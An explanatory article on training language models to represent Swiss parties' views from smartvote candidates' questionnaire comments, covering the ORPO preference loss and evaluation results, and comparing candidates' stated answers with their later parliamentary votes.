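# Stated positions and actual votes as training data for AI that represents many political viewpoints

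## Candidate questionnaires, recorded votes and AI for many viewpoints

Pluralistic alignment is AI research that tries to make AI systems serve people with differing values without imposing one set of values on everyone. One way to attempt this in politics is to train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on politicians' stated views. Pre-election questionnaires supply many such statements, but politicians' later votes in parliament do not always match their answers.

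A Swiss example shows how a candidate's questionnaire answer can be compared with a later vote. Before the 2019 national elections, smartvote (2019), a website that compares voters with candidates, asked everyone standing for parliament: "Are you in favour of lowering the voting age to 16?" Suppose that a candidate answered "rather yes" and won a seat in the National Council, the lower house. On 12 June 2023 the National Council held a roll-call vote, in which each member's choice is recorded by name, on a bill to lower the voting age to 16. According to the Swiss Parliament's *Abstimmungsprotokoll* (2023), the official record, "yes" meant dropping the bill and "no" meant sending it back to a committee to draft a law. The member therefore had to vote "no" to stay consistent with the 2019 answer. The result was 98 votes for "no" and 93 for "yes", with the centrist party group split 16 for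 dropping the bill and 13 against. In February 2024 the next parliament rejected the bill by 106 votes to 84, as Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament throws out right to vote at 16* reported.

The "rather yes" is a stated position, the answer a person, party or model gives when asked. The vote is an enacted position, one shown by an act with consequences. A developer who wants a model to represent this member's party can train it on the answers, the votes or both. Where answers and votes differ, that choice affects what the model will attribute to the party.

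### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for several goals. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three of them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about the car-free streets, such a model would describe the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for keeping access as it is. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Somebody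 has to decide which answers qualify, and a careless choice leads to false balance, where a poorly supported view gets as much space as a well supported one.

A steerable model answers from a viewpoint that someone has specified. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would explain that priority and apply it consistently to decisions about the streets. The risk is stereotyping, because a model given a viewpoint as broad as a whole political party may leave out the disagreements within it.

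A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 50 percent of residents want broad expansion, 30 percent want exemptions and 20 percent want no change, the model's answers over many repetitions should fall in the same proportions. Someone must decide whose opinions to match, and a model can match the overall proportions while being badly wrong about groups within the population. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still arrives at 50 percent overall, so if the groups were political parties, it would match overall public opinion while misrepresenting both parties.

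Political questionnaires are mainly useful for the steerable form. Each answer is labelled with the candidate's party, so a developer can instruct a model to respond as a member of that party and then compare the output with what the party's candidates wrote. The answers can also support an Overton-style overview. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Swiss candidates' comments. They propose generating one position per party and having a second model summarise them. The questionnaires are a weaker source for the distributional form, because parliamentary candidates are not a representative sample of voters.

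Most research has also focused on steerability and distributional matching. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 studies by their goal and by the people whose views set the standard, counting a study more than once if it covered several combinations of the two. Of the 38 entries, 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and four Overton.

Wu and Bodhwani stress that a steerable model's output must be faithful to the viewpoint in the instruction, not merely change when the instruction changes. This leaves open what the model should be faithful to when it represents a political party, whose politicians both declare positions and cast votes.

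### How a voting advice application works

A voting advice application is a website that compares a voter's answers to policy questions with those of candidates or parties and lists the closest matches. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries have had at least one. The Dutch StemWijzer grew from 6,500 users in its first online edition in 1998 to over 9 million in 2023, and Germans used the Wahl-O-Mat around 26 million times during the 2025 federal election.

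In the Dutch and German tools, each party gives one official answer per statement, while in the Swiss tool smartvote the candidates answer for themselves. The difference follows from the Swiss electoral system, where voters in most cantons can alter a party's list by entering one candidate twice or by adding candidates from other parties. The share of altered lists in the 2003 and 2007 elections ranged from 29 percent in Geneva to 78 percent in Valais, according to *The Strength of Promissory Representation* (Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner, 2009). Individual answers also preserve disagreement within a party that a single party answer would hide.

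The smartvote team writes a new questionnaire for each election. Before the 2019 elections it gathered over 1,500 suggestions, 1,200 of them from users of the site, according to smartvote's *Questionnaire*. Parties and interest groups can propose questions but do not help select them. The team looks for topics on which many candidates disagree, so the questionnaire shows how parties differ better than it shows what they have in common.

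For the 2023 National Council election, voters could choose between a 75-question version of the questionnaire and a 30-question one, according to smartvote's *National Council elections 2023*. Voters may skip questions. According to smartvote's *Frequently asked questions*, candidates must answer every question to appear in the ranking, and more than 4,900 people, around 85 percent of those who stood for the two chambers in 2023, completed the questionnaire.

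Most questions concern a specific policy and offer four answers, with no neutral option. The site converts these answers into numbers: "yes" is 100, "rather yes" 75, "rather no" 25 and "no" 0. Statements of general values use a seven-point scale and questions about public spending a five-point one, both with a middle option. Candidates can add a written comment to explain an answer. These comments matter a good deal for language models, because a score of 75 contains no reasons and no wording that a model could imitate.

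To compare a voter with a candidate, smartvote uses what it calls the city-block method. The program takes the difference between the two scores on each question, adds up the differences and divides the sum by the largest sum possible. Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* gives this small example:

| Question | Voter | Candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (100) | No (0) | 100 |
| 2 | Yes (100) | Rather no (25) | 75 |
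| 3 | Yes (100) | Rather yes (75) | 25 |
| 4 | Yes (100) | Yes (100) | 0 |

The differences add up to 200 out of a possible 400 for four questions, so the two people are at 50 percent of the maximum distance and their match is the remaining 50 percent. The match percentage is not the share of identical answers, since they gave the same answer to only one of the four questions. Voters can also make a question count double or half.

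The match percentage depends on the formula as well as the answers. Until 2025 smartvote measured straight-line distance by squaring each difference, adding the squares and taking the square root. Under that formula, which smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2019) describes, the four answers in the table would produce a match of about 36 percent.

Before such questionnaires existed, researchers who wanted to compare what politicians said with what they did mostly used party manifestos. Schwarz and colleagues point out that parties fill their manifestos with the issues that suit them, and often with goals that nobody opposes, without saying how to reach them. In a questionnaire, everyone must choose an answer to the same specific questions, so the answers are much easier to compare with votes or use as training data.

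### Four readings of a candidate's answer

A candidate who chooses "rather yes" may be stating a sincere belief, making a promise, sending a campaign signal or predicting their own conduct. The difference matters if the candidate later votes the other way, because that vote would break a promise or prove a prediction wrong, but the stated belief could still have been sincere.

The questionnaire's wording supports reading the answers as statements of belief. Its policy questions in 2019 used phrases such as "Are you in favour of", "Do you support" and "Should", and none asked candidates how they would vote if elected. If our member believed in a voting age of 16 when answering and later voted to drop the bill, the answer was still true at the time.

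Smartvote itself, however, calls the answers on its website "election promises". Schwarz and colleagues similarly argue that a candidate who makes an explicit or implicit promise to voters has a moral duty at least to try to keep it, though they allow representatives to adapt when conditions change. On this view, a member who votes to drop the bill must justify that vote, whatever they privately thought in 2019. In a 2006 survey that Schwarz and colleagues cite, roughly 30 percent of respondents disagreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises, but most of the research they review found that governing parties fulfil at least 70 percent of their pledges.

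Candidates also use their answers to win votes, even when the answers are sincere. The site advertises itself to candidates as a way to become visible to voters, and it ranks only those who complete the questionnaire. To be ranked, a candidate with no opinion on the electricity market must still pick one of four answers, and may well pick the one most popular with voters in the canton. Schwarz and colleagues mention strategic answering as one possible reason why some members later vote differently from how they answered.

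Finally, someone may use the answer to forecast what the candidate will do in office. The forecast can be wrong even if the candidate answered honestly. Our candidate might have answered "rather yes" because they favoured the lower voting age, while expecting the party group to oppose it and intending to vote with the group.

Several research groups have compared candidates' questionnaire answers with their later votes. These comparisons show how well the answers predict votes and, if the answers count as promises, how often candidates kept them. They reveal much less about whether the answers were sincere, because a high rate of agreement may come from conviction, from a sense of obligation, or from the party having held the same view all along.

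### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists make a related distinction between stated preferences, which people report when asked, and revealed preferences, which observers infer from people's choices. A shopper may tell an interviewer that she would pay extra for fair-trade coffee and then buy the cheapest packet. Economists often give more weight to the purchase because it involves spending money and the answer does not. By analogy, a questionnaire answer is a stated preference and a vote is a revealed one, but the vote does not necessarily show what the politician really wants.

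The conclusion does not follow so easily, because a member of parliament, unlike a shopper, chooses as part of a group. Schwarz and colleagues point to peer pressure as a likely reason members change position, even though the leaders of Swiss party groups have few formal means of discipline. A vote cast under such pressure may reflect a member's wish to stay on good terms with the group more than any opinion about 16-year-olds.

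Compromise can also make a party's votes differ from its stated positions. Switzerland has no fixed governing coalition, so majorities form case by case, often when the centre parties side with the left or the right. A text that wins a majority this way is unlikely to match the programme of every party that votes for it. The same problem arises in formal coalitions. Schwarz and colleagues recall that the German vice-chancellor Franz Müntefering complained in 2006 that it was unfair to hold the coalition to what had been said in the campaign.

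The vote may also concern something slightly different from the question. In June 2023 the National Council decided whether a committee should draft a law to lower the voting age, not whether to lower it. A supporter of the idea might have voted to drop the bill because it seemed hopeless, and a sceptic might have voted to keep it in order to see a draft. The official record contains only their "yes" or "no", with no equivalent of "rather".

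Whether questionnaires or votes are the better source depends on what the user wants to know. The voting record shows what a party has done with its seats, although members can vote only on what reaches the floor. Votes also affect other people, and members have to defend them in public. Candidates' questionnaire answers may be a better guide to what they believe or how they argue, because they gave them before the bargaining began.

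### How preference pairs train a language model

Whichever source a developer chooses, the material must be in a form that can change a model's behaviour. A language model produces text piece by piece, each time calculating the probability of each possible next piece. Training adjusts the very large set of internal numbers that determine these probabilities.

One common method uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The training program calculates the probability the model currently gives each answer, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. After many thousands of these adjustments, the model tends to write like the preferred answers, even for prompts that were not in the training data.

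Developers often obtain the pairs by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Sorensen and colleagues note that this approach assumes a model should fit the "average" human preference and treats disagreement among people as noise. This is a serious defect on contested political questions, because if 60 percent of raters favour one side, training pushes the model towards that side for every user.

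Naming a viewpoint in the prompt avoids this problem. In the pairs that Stammbach and colleagues built, the prompt states a party, a language and a political issue. The preferred answer is a comment on that issue by a candidate of the named party, and the rejected answer is a comment on the same issue, in the same language, by a candidate of another party. If the prompt names the Social Democrats, a Social Democrat's comment on the voting age can be the preferred answer and a comment from the right-wing Swiss People's Party the rejected one. The two can be swapped when the prompt names the People's Party. The model therefore learns which arguments belong with which party, rather than that either comment is better in general.

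The method uses only text and labels. Suppose our member had explained their "rather yes" answer from 2019 in a comment, and then voted in 2023 to drop the bill. Unless the developer adds the vote to the data, the comment remains a preferred answer for that party, and training makes the model more likely to argue for a voting age of 16 in the party's name.

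## A Swiss language model trained on candidates' comments

In 2024, Stammbach and colleagues trained a language model to express the views of Swiss parties, using candidates' smartvote comments but no votes, party programmes or news reports. This makes it the clearest case of self-declared positions used as a training signal.

The project responded to ChatGPT's difficulty representing different parties' views. When the researchers had it fill in the 30-question smartvote survey for the 2023 election, seven of the twelve candidates who matched it best belonged to the Green Liberals or their youth party. Telling ChatGPT 3.5 which party to speak for barely changed its answers. It gave almost the same reply for the Social Democrats, the centre-right FDP and the right-wing Swiss People's Party when asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities. It said yes, and that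 vouchers for pupils from low-income families could help. The researchers judged that this reply fitted the Social Democrats well and the other two parties badly.

### The comments and their labels

A smartvote comment can be up to 500 characters long. Vamvas and Sennrich (2020), in *X-stance*, had already turned 67,000 of these comments, on more than 150 questions, into a public dataset for training programs to detect stance, which means deciding whether a text argues for or against something. They labelled each comment using the candidate's own answer, counting "yes" and "rather yes" as in favour and "rather no" and "no" as against. The dataset contains no personal attributes, to protect the candidates' anonymity, so a developer could use it to train a model to argue for or against a proposal but not to speak for a party.

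Stammbach and colleagues used the same source but kept 33 attributes, such as the candidate's party, language, canton, age, profession and favourite films. Their data contains about 100,000 comments from the national elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023. About three quarters are in German, 22 percent in French and 2 percent in Italian. The training set contains 92,986 comments on 203 questions. The researchers set aside the comments on 14 other questions, which appeared only in the 2023 survey, for development and testing. The model therefore had to state party positions on questions that were not in its training data, although 14 questions are a small sample of Swiss politics.

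The comments are spread unevenly across parties, with 15,589 from the party that contributed the most and 3,595 from the tenth-largest contributor. Some comments take no side. Asked about cutting social benefits for large families and young adults, one candidate wrote only that it was important to look at the individual people concerned. Thousands of candidates compete for the 200 seats in the National Council, so most of those who commented never sat in parliament, and most of the training data cannot be compared with parliamentary votes.

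### Building a preference pair

The prompt has a fixed wording with gaps for a party, a language and an issue. It describes the model as a Swiss policy adviser who belongs to that party and replies in that language, then asks for its opinion on the issue. The training program then draws the preferred comment from the named party's candidates and the rejected comment from those of any other party.

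The following pair, built by hand, uses a real smartvote question and two real comments in Vamvas and Sennrich's translation:

| Part of the pair | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Party: FDP. Language: German. Issue: should Switzerland seek a free trade agreement with the USA? |
| Preferred answer | "With our second most important trading partner we should have a free trade agreement." |
| Rejected answer | "The free trade agreements jeopardize the quality of the Swiss products." |

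This example treats the first author as an FDP candidate and the second as a Green, but these labels are invented because the public dataset has none. The second comment was originally in French, so the real procedure would have needed a German one instead. The two comments in a pair need to share an issue and a language, because the model could otherwise tell them apart by topic or language and learn nothing about the parties.

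In this pair the two candidates disagree, but the sampling does not ensure that. The program checks that the party labels differ, but not whether the candidates answered "yes" or "no". For example, if the prompt names the Social Democrats and the issue is more state money for reducing health insurance premiums, the program may pair a supportive comment from a Social Democrat with an equally supportive one from a Green. The rejected answer then expresses the same position as the preferred one and differs only in wording, emphasis and reasons.

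A candidate may also disagree with their own party. If the program draws a comment by an FDP candidate who opposes free trade agreements, that comment becomes the preferred answer for the FDP, and another party's comment in favour of them may become the rejected one. Over many pairs, a party's common view should outweigh the rare one. But when two parties have similar platforms, much of what the model learns may be a difference in style.

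Stammbach and colleagues regard this sensitivity as an advantage, since the training pushes apart comments that "might only differ in subtle nuances". A developer who cared more about positions could require the two candidates to have given opposite answers to the question. Stammbach and colleagues tried something related on Vamvas and Sennrich's data, instructing the model to argue for or against a proposal instead of naming a party. The results looked varied on a quick reading, but the researchers did not evaluate them fully.

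The prompt also omits the year, so a comment from 2015 and one from 2023 count equally as the party's view, even if the party changed its position in between. Stammbach and colleagues acknowledge that parties may have changed their positions and leave open how to account for this in a model.

### The ORPO loss

During training, a formula known as a loss turns the model's performance on each example into a number, and the training program adjusts the model to make that number smaller. Stammbach and colleagues used a loss called ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, which Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, had introduced a few months earlier:

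$$\text{loss for one pair} = \mathcal{L}_{SFT} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{OR}$$

The program averages this loss over all pairs. In the formulas below, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{SFT}$, stands for supervised fine-tuning, which is plain imitation of the preferred answer. It equals $-\log P(y_w|x)$, so it shrinks as the preferred comment becomes more probable. Since a model writes text in small pieces, the probability of a whole comment depends on the probabilities of its pieces:

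$$\log P(y|x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $m$ is the number of pieces in the comment, $y_t$ is the piece at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Dividing by $m$ gives an average per piece, so a long comment doesn't look less probable than a short one just because of its length.

When Hong and colleagues trained a small model only to imitate preferred answers, the rejected answers also became more probable, because the two kinds of answer had so much in common. Training on Swiss comments would be prone to the same problem. A Social Democrat and a member of the People's Party who write about the same question use similar vocabulary and tend to write a sentence or two, so training a model to imitate one of them also makes the other's comment more probable.

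The second term counteracts this by comparing the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{OR} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w|x)}{\text{odds}(y_l|x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y|x) = \frac{P(y|x)}{1-P(y|x)}$$

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of not getting it. The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds ratio that gives the method its name. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the odds ratio is $r$, the term simplifies to $-\log\frac{r}{1+r}$, which approaches zero as the odds of the preferred answer grow relative to those of the other answer.

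Suppose the model in the free trade example gives the preferred comment an average probability of 0.5 per piece and the rejected comment 0.4. The odds are 1 for the preferred comment and about 0.67 for the rejected one, so the odds ratio is 1.5 and $\mathcal{L}_{OR}$ is about 0.51. If training lowers the rejected comment's probability to 0.2, its odds fall to 0.25, the ratio rises to 4, and $\mathcal{L}_{OR}$ drops to about 0.22. $\mathcal{L}_{SFT}$ stays at 0.69 because it depends only on the preferred comment.

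The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so the comparison corrects imitation only slightly. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the total loss in the example falls from 0.74 to 0.72.

Stammbach and colleagues applied this loss to the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3, using settings from the ORPO paper. They also tried two other common methods of training on preferences, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Neither produced satisfactory text at first, and they did not pursue them, though they expect other methods could work as well.

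### How closely the model's answers resembled the comments

To test how much the answers for different parties differed, the researchers calculated the Jaccard similarity between answers on each issue. This is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. The ORPO model averaged 0.24, about half the overlap of ChatGPT 3.5 without examples. Its answers on equal educational opportunities now differed by party. For the FDP it wrote that the cantons are responsible for schools, and for the People's Party that promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution. Low overlap does not establish that the answers match the parties' views, since a model that gave each party a random opinion would also score well.

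To compare the output with real comments, the researchers used MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. A separate language model converts both collections into numerical representations, and the score rises towards 1 as the two become harder to distinguish. Over the 14 unseen questions the results were:

| Model | MAUVE score |
|---|---|
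| Llama 3, no examples | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, no examples | 0.24 |
| Llama 3, plain fine-tuning | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, a few example comments in the prompt | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, ORPO | 0.64 |

The difference between 0.38 and 0.64 suggests that comparison with other parties' comments improves results a good deal over imitation alone. Part of the gap between this model and the untrained ones probably reflects style. Candidates often write one blunt sentence, while ChatGPT produces tidy paragraphs, and a few examples doubled ChatGPT's score. MAUVE also compares whole collections of text, so a model could score well while attributing some opinions to the wrong party. All the chatbots in the table are from 2024 or earlier, so their low scores are weak evidence about current ones.

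As a more direct test of accuracy, an annotator with a political science degree compared two answers to the same prompt and chose the better one, without knowing which models had written them. The annotator preferred the ORPO model's answer in about 60 percent of its comparisons.

 

The annotator's instructions were to prefer the answer closer to real comments by the party's candidates and to use personal knowledge of the party's position. That knowledge may have included how the party had voted, but the test cannot separate it from the rest.

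To check the annotator's reliability, the researchers and the mayor of a Swiss city discussed 40 comparisons at length and agreed on a verdict for each. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the annotator and the group was 0.55, or 0.84 with ties excluded. The annotator, though a trained observer of Swiss politics, did not always know the party's position. Kappa was 0.61 where they felt fairly sure of it and 0.34 where they were close to guessing.

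The researchers also sorted 68 comparisons with a clear winner by why the losing answer lost. In 35 cases the losing answer was inaccurate, and the ORPO model won 60 percent of these. In 27 cases the losing answer was less nuanced, and the ORPO model won 44 percent. The remaining six involved problems such as bad grammar or the wrong language, and the ORPO model won half of them. These percentages imply about 36 wins in 68, a narrower lead than the overall figure of 60 percent suggests. The trained model was better at identifying a party's position than at explaining it, which is unsurprising given that it learned from very short comments.

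These tests measure how closely the model's answers resemble what candidates wrote and, through the annotator, what an informed observer believes a party stands for. None of them, including those in the paper's appendices, compares the model's answers with votes in parliament. Swiss candidates' answers do not always match their later votes, so a model could reproduce the comments perfectly and still be wrong about how a party's members voted in office.

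### Merging the answers into an overview

Stammbach and colleagues produce their proposed balanced overview with a short program that prompts the trained model for each party's position in turn and passes the answers to GPT-4o to summarise.

They illustrated the procedure with the question about educational opportunities. GPT-4o's overview of ChatGPT's near-identical answers described a broad consensus across the political spectrum in favour of more state action. Its overview of the trained model's answers described a dispute in which some parties wanted more state involvement, others considered schools a matter for the cantons, and others thought existing opportunities sufficient.

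The second overview is more accurate, but it refers only to "some parties" and "others", so a voter cannot tell who holds which view. It also leaves out disagreement among a party's candidates, because each party has only one answer. Since GPT-4o works from the generated answers, it cannot detect when one misstates a party's position.

### Later models trained on declared positions

The closest successor also uses smartvote. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents. For the Swiss candidates, they used 48 questions for training and 12 for testing, and reduced the four possible answers to "yes" and "no". They trained each model first on written arguments, then had it write a short rationale and choose an answer, rewarding it when the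 answer matched the candidate's.

The best version scored 70.7 on the Swiss test, where random guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction 100. Berdoz and colleagues also tried ORPO with Stammbach and colleagues' settings, and it scored 43.5 with a Llama model and about 24 with two others. The 2024 model learned from tens of thousands of comments to write in a party's name, while these models had to predict one person's answers from 48 other answers. Because the tasks differed, the low scores do not refute the earlier result, but they suggest that a method that produces convincing party comments may be a poor way to reproduce an individual's positions.

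The rationales in this later work are also synthetic. Another language model wrote arguments for both sides of each question, so a trained model may give the candidate's answer for reasons that the candidate never expressed. The models also drifted towards the middle. Those trained on left-wing and centrist candidates were further right than the candidates, and those trained on right-wing candidates were further left. The models therefore differed less from each other than the candidates did, while a developer who wants to represent many viewpoints would want to preserve those differences.

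Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used party manifestos instead in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* They turned statements from English-language manifestos into preference pairs, marking the answer that agreed or disagreed with each statement as preferred, depending on whether they wanted to move the model left or right. They then tested two models on 239 statements from European voting advice applications in five languages. Although all the training data were in English, opinions shifted by a similar amount in German, French, Spanish and Italian. In Switzerland, if a party's French-speaking and German-speaking candidates disagree, a model trained mostly on German comments may therefore attribute the German speakers' view to both groups, even when the prompt names the language.

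Speeches are another source of declared positions. A few months before the Swiss study, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, trained models on speeches by five party groups in the European Parliament and tested them on a questionnaire that national parties had answered before the 2019 election. The models for the Greens, the left and the far right came close to their parties' answers. The models for the broad centre-right and centre-left groups were less accurate, probably because those groups' members disagree more. The models also often chose one answer and then wrote a justification for the opposite one, so a test that looks only at the chosen option can be misleading.

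Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025), in *ParliaBench*, trained five models on about 448,000 speeches from the British parliament. One of their measures, Party Alignment, converts a generated speech into a list of numbers and compares it with the average for real speeches by the same party. Training improved most of the models' scores, but a speech can sound like Labour without taking the position Labour took when the House voted. Helm and Chen (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, also judged models by how closely their output resembled real text, and found that posts generated from the past tweets of members of Congress were largely indistinguishable from real ones.

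Tools that voters use may not match even the parties' declared positions. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) describes a test of Wahl.Chat, a chatbot offering information about party positions before the 2025 German election. The chatbot's answers differed from the parties' own answers to the Wahl-O-Mat on 25 percent of the statements.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) also uses parliamentary records. It simulates Swiss members of parliament from legislative records for 2003 to 2023 and has members of the same party deliberate about twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The resulting statements often covered more of the views within a party than its official communications did, mainly for left and centre parties. Here too, the test measures the range of opinions in a text, not whether a simulated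 member would vote like the real one.

### Tests against votes

None of these studies tests whether a model trained on declared positions can predict votes. Two other studies compare language models' output with votes, but they prompt existing models rather than train them on politicians' statements.

In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) gave models a short profile of each member and speeches from the debate, then asked them to predict the member's vote. Their data covered 27,770 votes by 710 members on 47 proposals. The best model scored 0.793 out of 1, compared with 0.666 for always predicting the most common vote. The model rarely predicted abstentions and did worst for groups at the edges of the political spectrum. National party was the most useful item in the profile. When the researchers replaced the speeches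 with artificial ones arguing the opposite, the version they tested dropped only from 0.772 to 0.753, which suggests that it relied more on who the member was than on what the speakers had said.

In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) asked models to place 225 members of the Swiss National Council on a left-right scale, then compared the results with positions calculated from 1,000 randomly chosen votes between 2015 and 2019. The best version received information about each member's party, committees and other roles, along with three worked examples. It ranked the members almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its average error was 0.58 points on the scale, compared with 0.30 for simply giving every member their party's average position, although that method had the advantage of using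 averages calculated from the votes themselves. The comparison still shows that a model can put politicians in nearly the right order while misjudging how far apart they are.

The model also made systematic errors, placing the Greens further left than their votes did and the Social Democrats further right. Yuan and colleagues attribute the Greens' placement to the party's reputation as the more left-wing of the two, whereas its members in this parliament had often voted closer to the centre to strengthen alliances with centrist members.

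## Swiss candidates' answers compared with their votes

Stammbach and colleagues trained their model on smartvote comments without looking at votes, but political scientists had already compared smartvote answers with votes for an earlier period. Schwarz and colleagues (2009) matched candidates' answers with National Council votes between 2003 and 2009 and found that members voted as they had answered about 85 percent of the time. Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner gave the same figure for the same period in a 2010 journal article, *Pre-Election Positions and Voting Behaviour in Parliament*. In *Keeping Promises* (2014), Fivaz, Louwerse and Schwarz applied slightly different rules to the same 34 questions, added a Dutch comparison and reported a Swiss rate of 86.3 percent.

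These percentages are congruence rates, the share of matched question-and-vote pairs in which the vote agrees with the earlier answer. The votes took place at least six years before candidates wrote the earliest comments in the Swiss model's training data, so the studies are evidence about smartvote answers in general and cannot confirm or refute any particular comment in that data.

### Matching questions to votes

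The smartvote questionnaires of 2003 and 2007 contained 70 and 73 questions. Schwarz and colleagues searched the parliamentary debates for votes on identical or nearly identical proposals and found 34. The topics include membership of the European Union, the privatisation of the telephone company Swisscom, legal cannabis, a minimum wage and a ban on building minarets. In one of the 34 cases, the 2007 questionnaire asked about giving 16-year-olds the vote, and the National Council voted on the idea on 24 September 2008.

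About three quarters of the questions have no matching vote. Some proposals never reached the floor, and some questions were too broad to pair with a single vote. Fivaz and colleagues therefore caution that a high rate of agreement between answers and votes on the matched questions may not extend to everything members vote on.

The researchers compared answers from 2003 only with votes up to 2007, and answers from 2007 only with later votes, so that no answer was more than four years old. They made an exception for five votes that the outgoing parliament held shortly before an election. Members answered and voted on these within the same few months, and may have given smartvote the position they were about to defend in the chamber, or had just defended. These pairs probably raise the congruence rate a little.

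A questionnaire has four answers and a vote has "yes", "no" and abstention, so the researchers needed a rule for comparing them:

| Answer before the election | Member votes "yes" | Member votes "no" | Member abstains | Member is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "rather yes" | Congruent | Not congruent | 2009: not congruent; 2014: left out | Left out |
| "Rather no" or "no" | Not congruent | Congruent | 2009: not congruent; 2014: left out | Left out |

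In the table, a "yes" vote means support for the proposal in the question. Researchers have to check what a "yes" meant in each official vote, because a "yes" to the motion can be a vote against the proposal, as it was in the June 2023 vote on the voting age.

The rule treats "yes" and "rather yes" alike, so a member who answered "rather yes" and then voted "no" counts as having changed position. Schwarz and colleagues also tried finer scales with up to five levels, and largely the same factors made a change more likely.

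Abstentions are harder to interpret. A member who promised to support a proposal and then abstained did not cast the promised vote, which supports the 2009 rule, but did not vote against the proposal either. Fivaz and colleagues left such cases out. Their data contain 4,800 individual votes, compared with 4,944 in the 2009 paper. If all 144 missing votes were abstentions, counting them as changes of position would lower the 2014 rate from 86.3 percent to just under 84 percent.

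Both teams left out absences, which may make members look slightly more consistent with their answers than they are. Some members are absent because they are ill or travelling, but a member whose earlier answer conflicts with the party group's position can also leave the chamber to avoid voting.

Both datasets cover 254 members, including those who replaced a colleague during the term. Members who never filled in the questionnaire are missing. Smartvote had answers from only 69.5 percent of the members elected in 2003, but the share had risen to 93.5 percent by 2007.

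### Congruence by party

The overall rate hides large differences between parties:

| Party | 2009 paper (average member) | Lowest and highest member, 2009 paper | 2014 study (all votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 89.4% | 75% and 97% | 93.7% |
| Social Democrats | 90.7% | 71% and 100% | 93.4% |
| Swiss People's Party | 84.1% | 68% and 94% | 86.6% |
| FDP (Liberals) | 77.2% | 50% and 94% | 80.3% |
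| Christian Democrats | 72.5% | 50% and 86% | 75.8% |

The 2014 rates are higher for every party, largely because of the abstentions. The calculation also differs, in that Schwarz and colleagues averaged the members' individual rates, while Fivaz and colleagues pooled all of a party's votes, which gives more weight to members with more matched votes. The order of the parties is almost the same in both studies.

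The matched votes in the 2014 data split almost evenly between 2,357 "yes" and 2,381 "no", so always guessing "yes" would have been right about half the time. Compared with that, 86 percent is a strong result, and even the Christian Democrats' 76 percent is well above chance, though about one in four of their matched votes still contradicted what the member had told voters.

Schwarz and colleagues attribute the low rates in the centre at least partly to the compromises that the Christian Democrats and the FDP make as the parties that usually build majorities. The party rates and statistical estimates of Fivaz and colleagues also show that members of centre parties are less likely to keep their positions, although a sentence in their conclusion mistakenly says the opposite.

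The contrast may be more between the left and everyone else than between the centre and the two ends. When Fivaz and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each party and held other factors constant, the Greens and Social Democrats kept their positions more often than the Christian Democrats did. They found no clear difference between the Christian Democrats and the People's Party, even though the People's Party is far from the centre and its raw rate of keeping positions is almost eleven points higher.

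### Strong and weak answers

The 2014 study also contains a breakdown by the answer the member originally gave, for 4,738 of the votes. The percentages in the last column follow from its counts:

| Answer | Later voted "yes" | Later voted "no" | Kept the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1,701 | 163 | 91% |
| "Rather yes" | 394 | 226 | 64% |
| "Rather no" | 146 | 337 | 70% |
| "No" | 116 | 1,655 | 93% |

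Together, members kept 92 percent of their strong answers and 66 percent of their weak ones. The overall rate is closer to the first figure because more than three quarters of the answers were a plain "yes" or "no". Judging by these figures alone, a "rather yes" had a little more than a one in three chance of ending in a "no" vote, so the imaginary candidate who answered "rather yes" on the voting age and later voted to drop the bill is not unusual.

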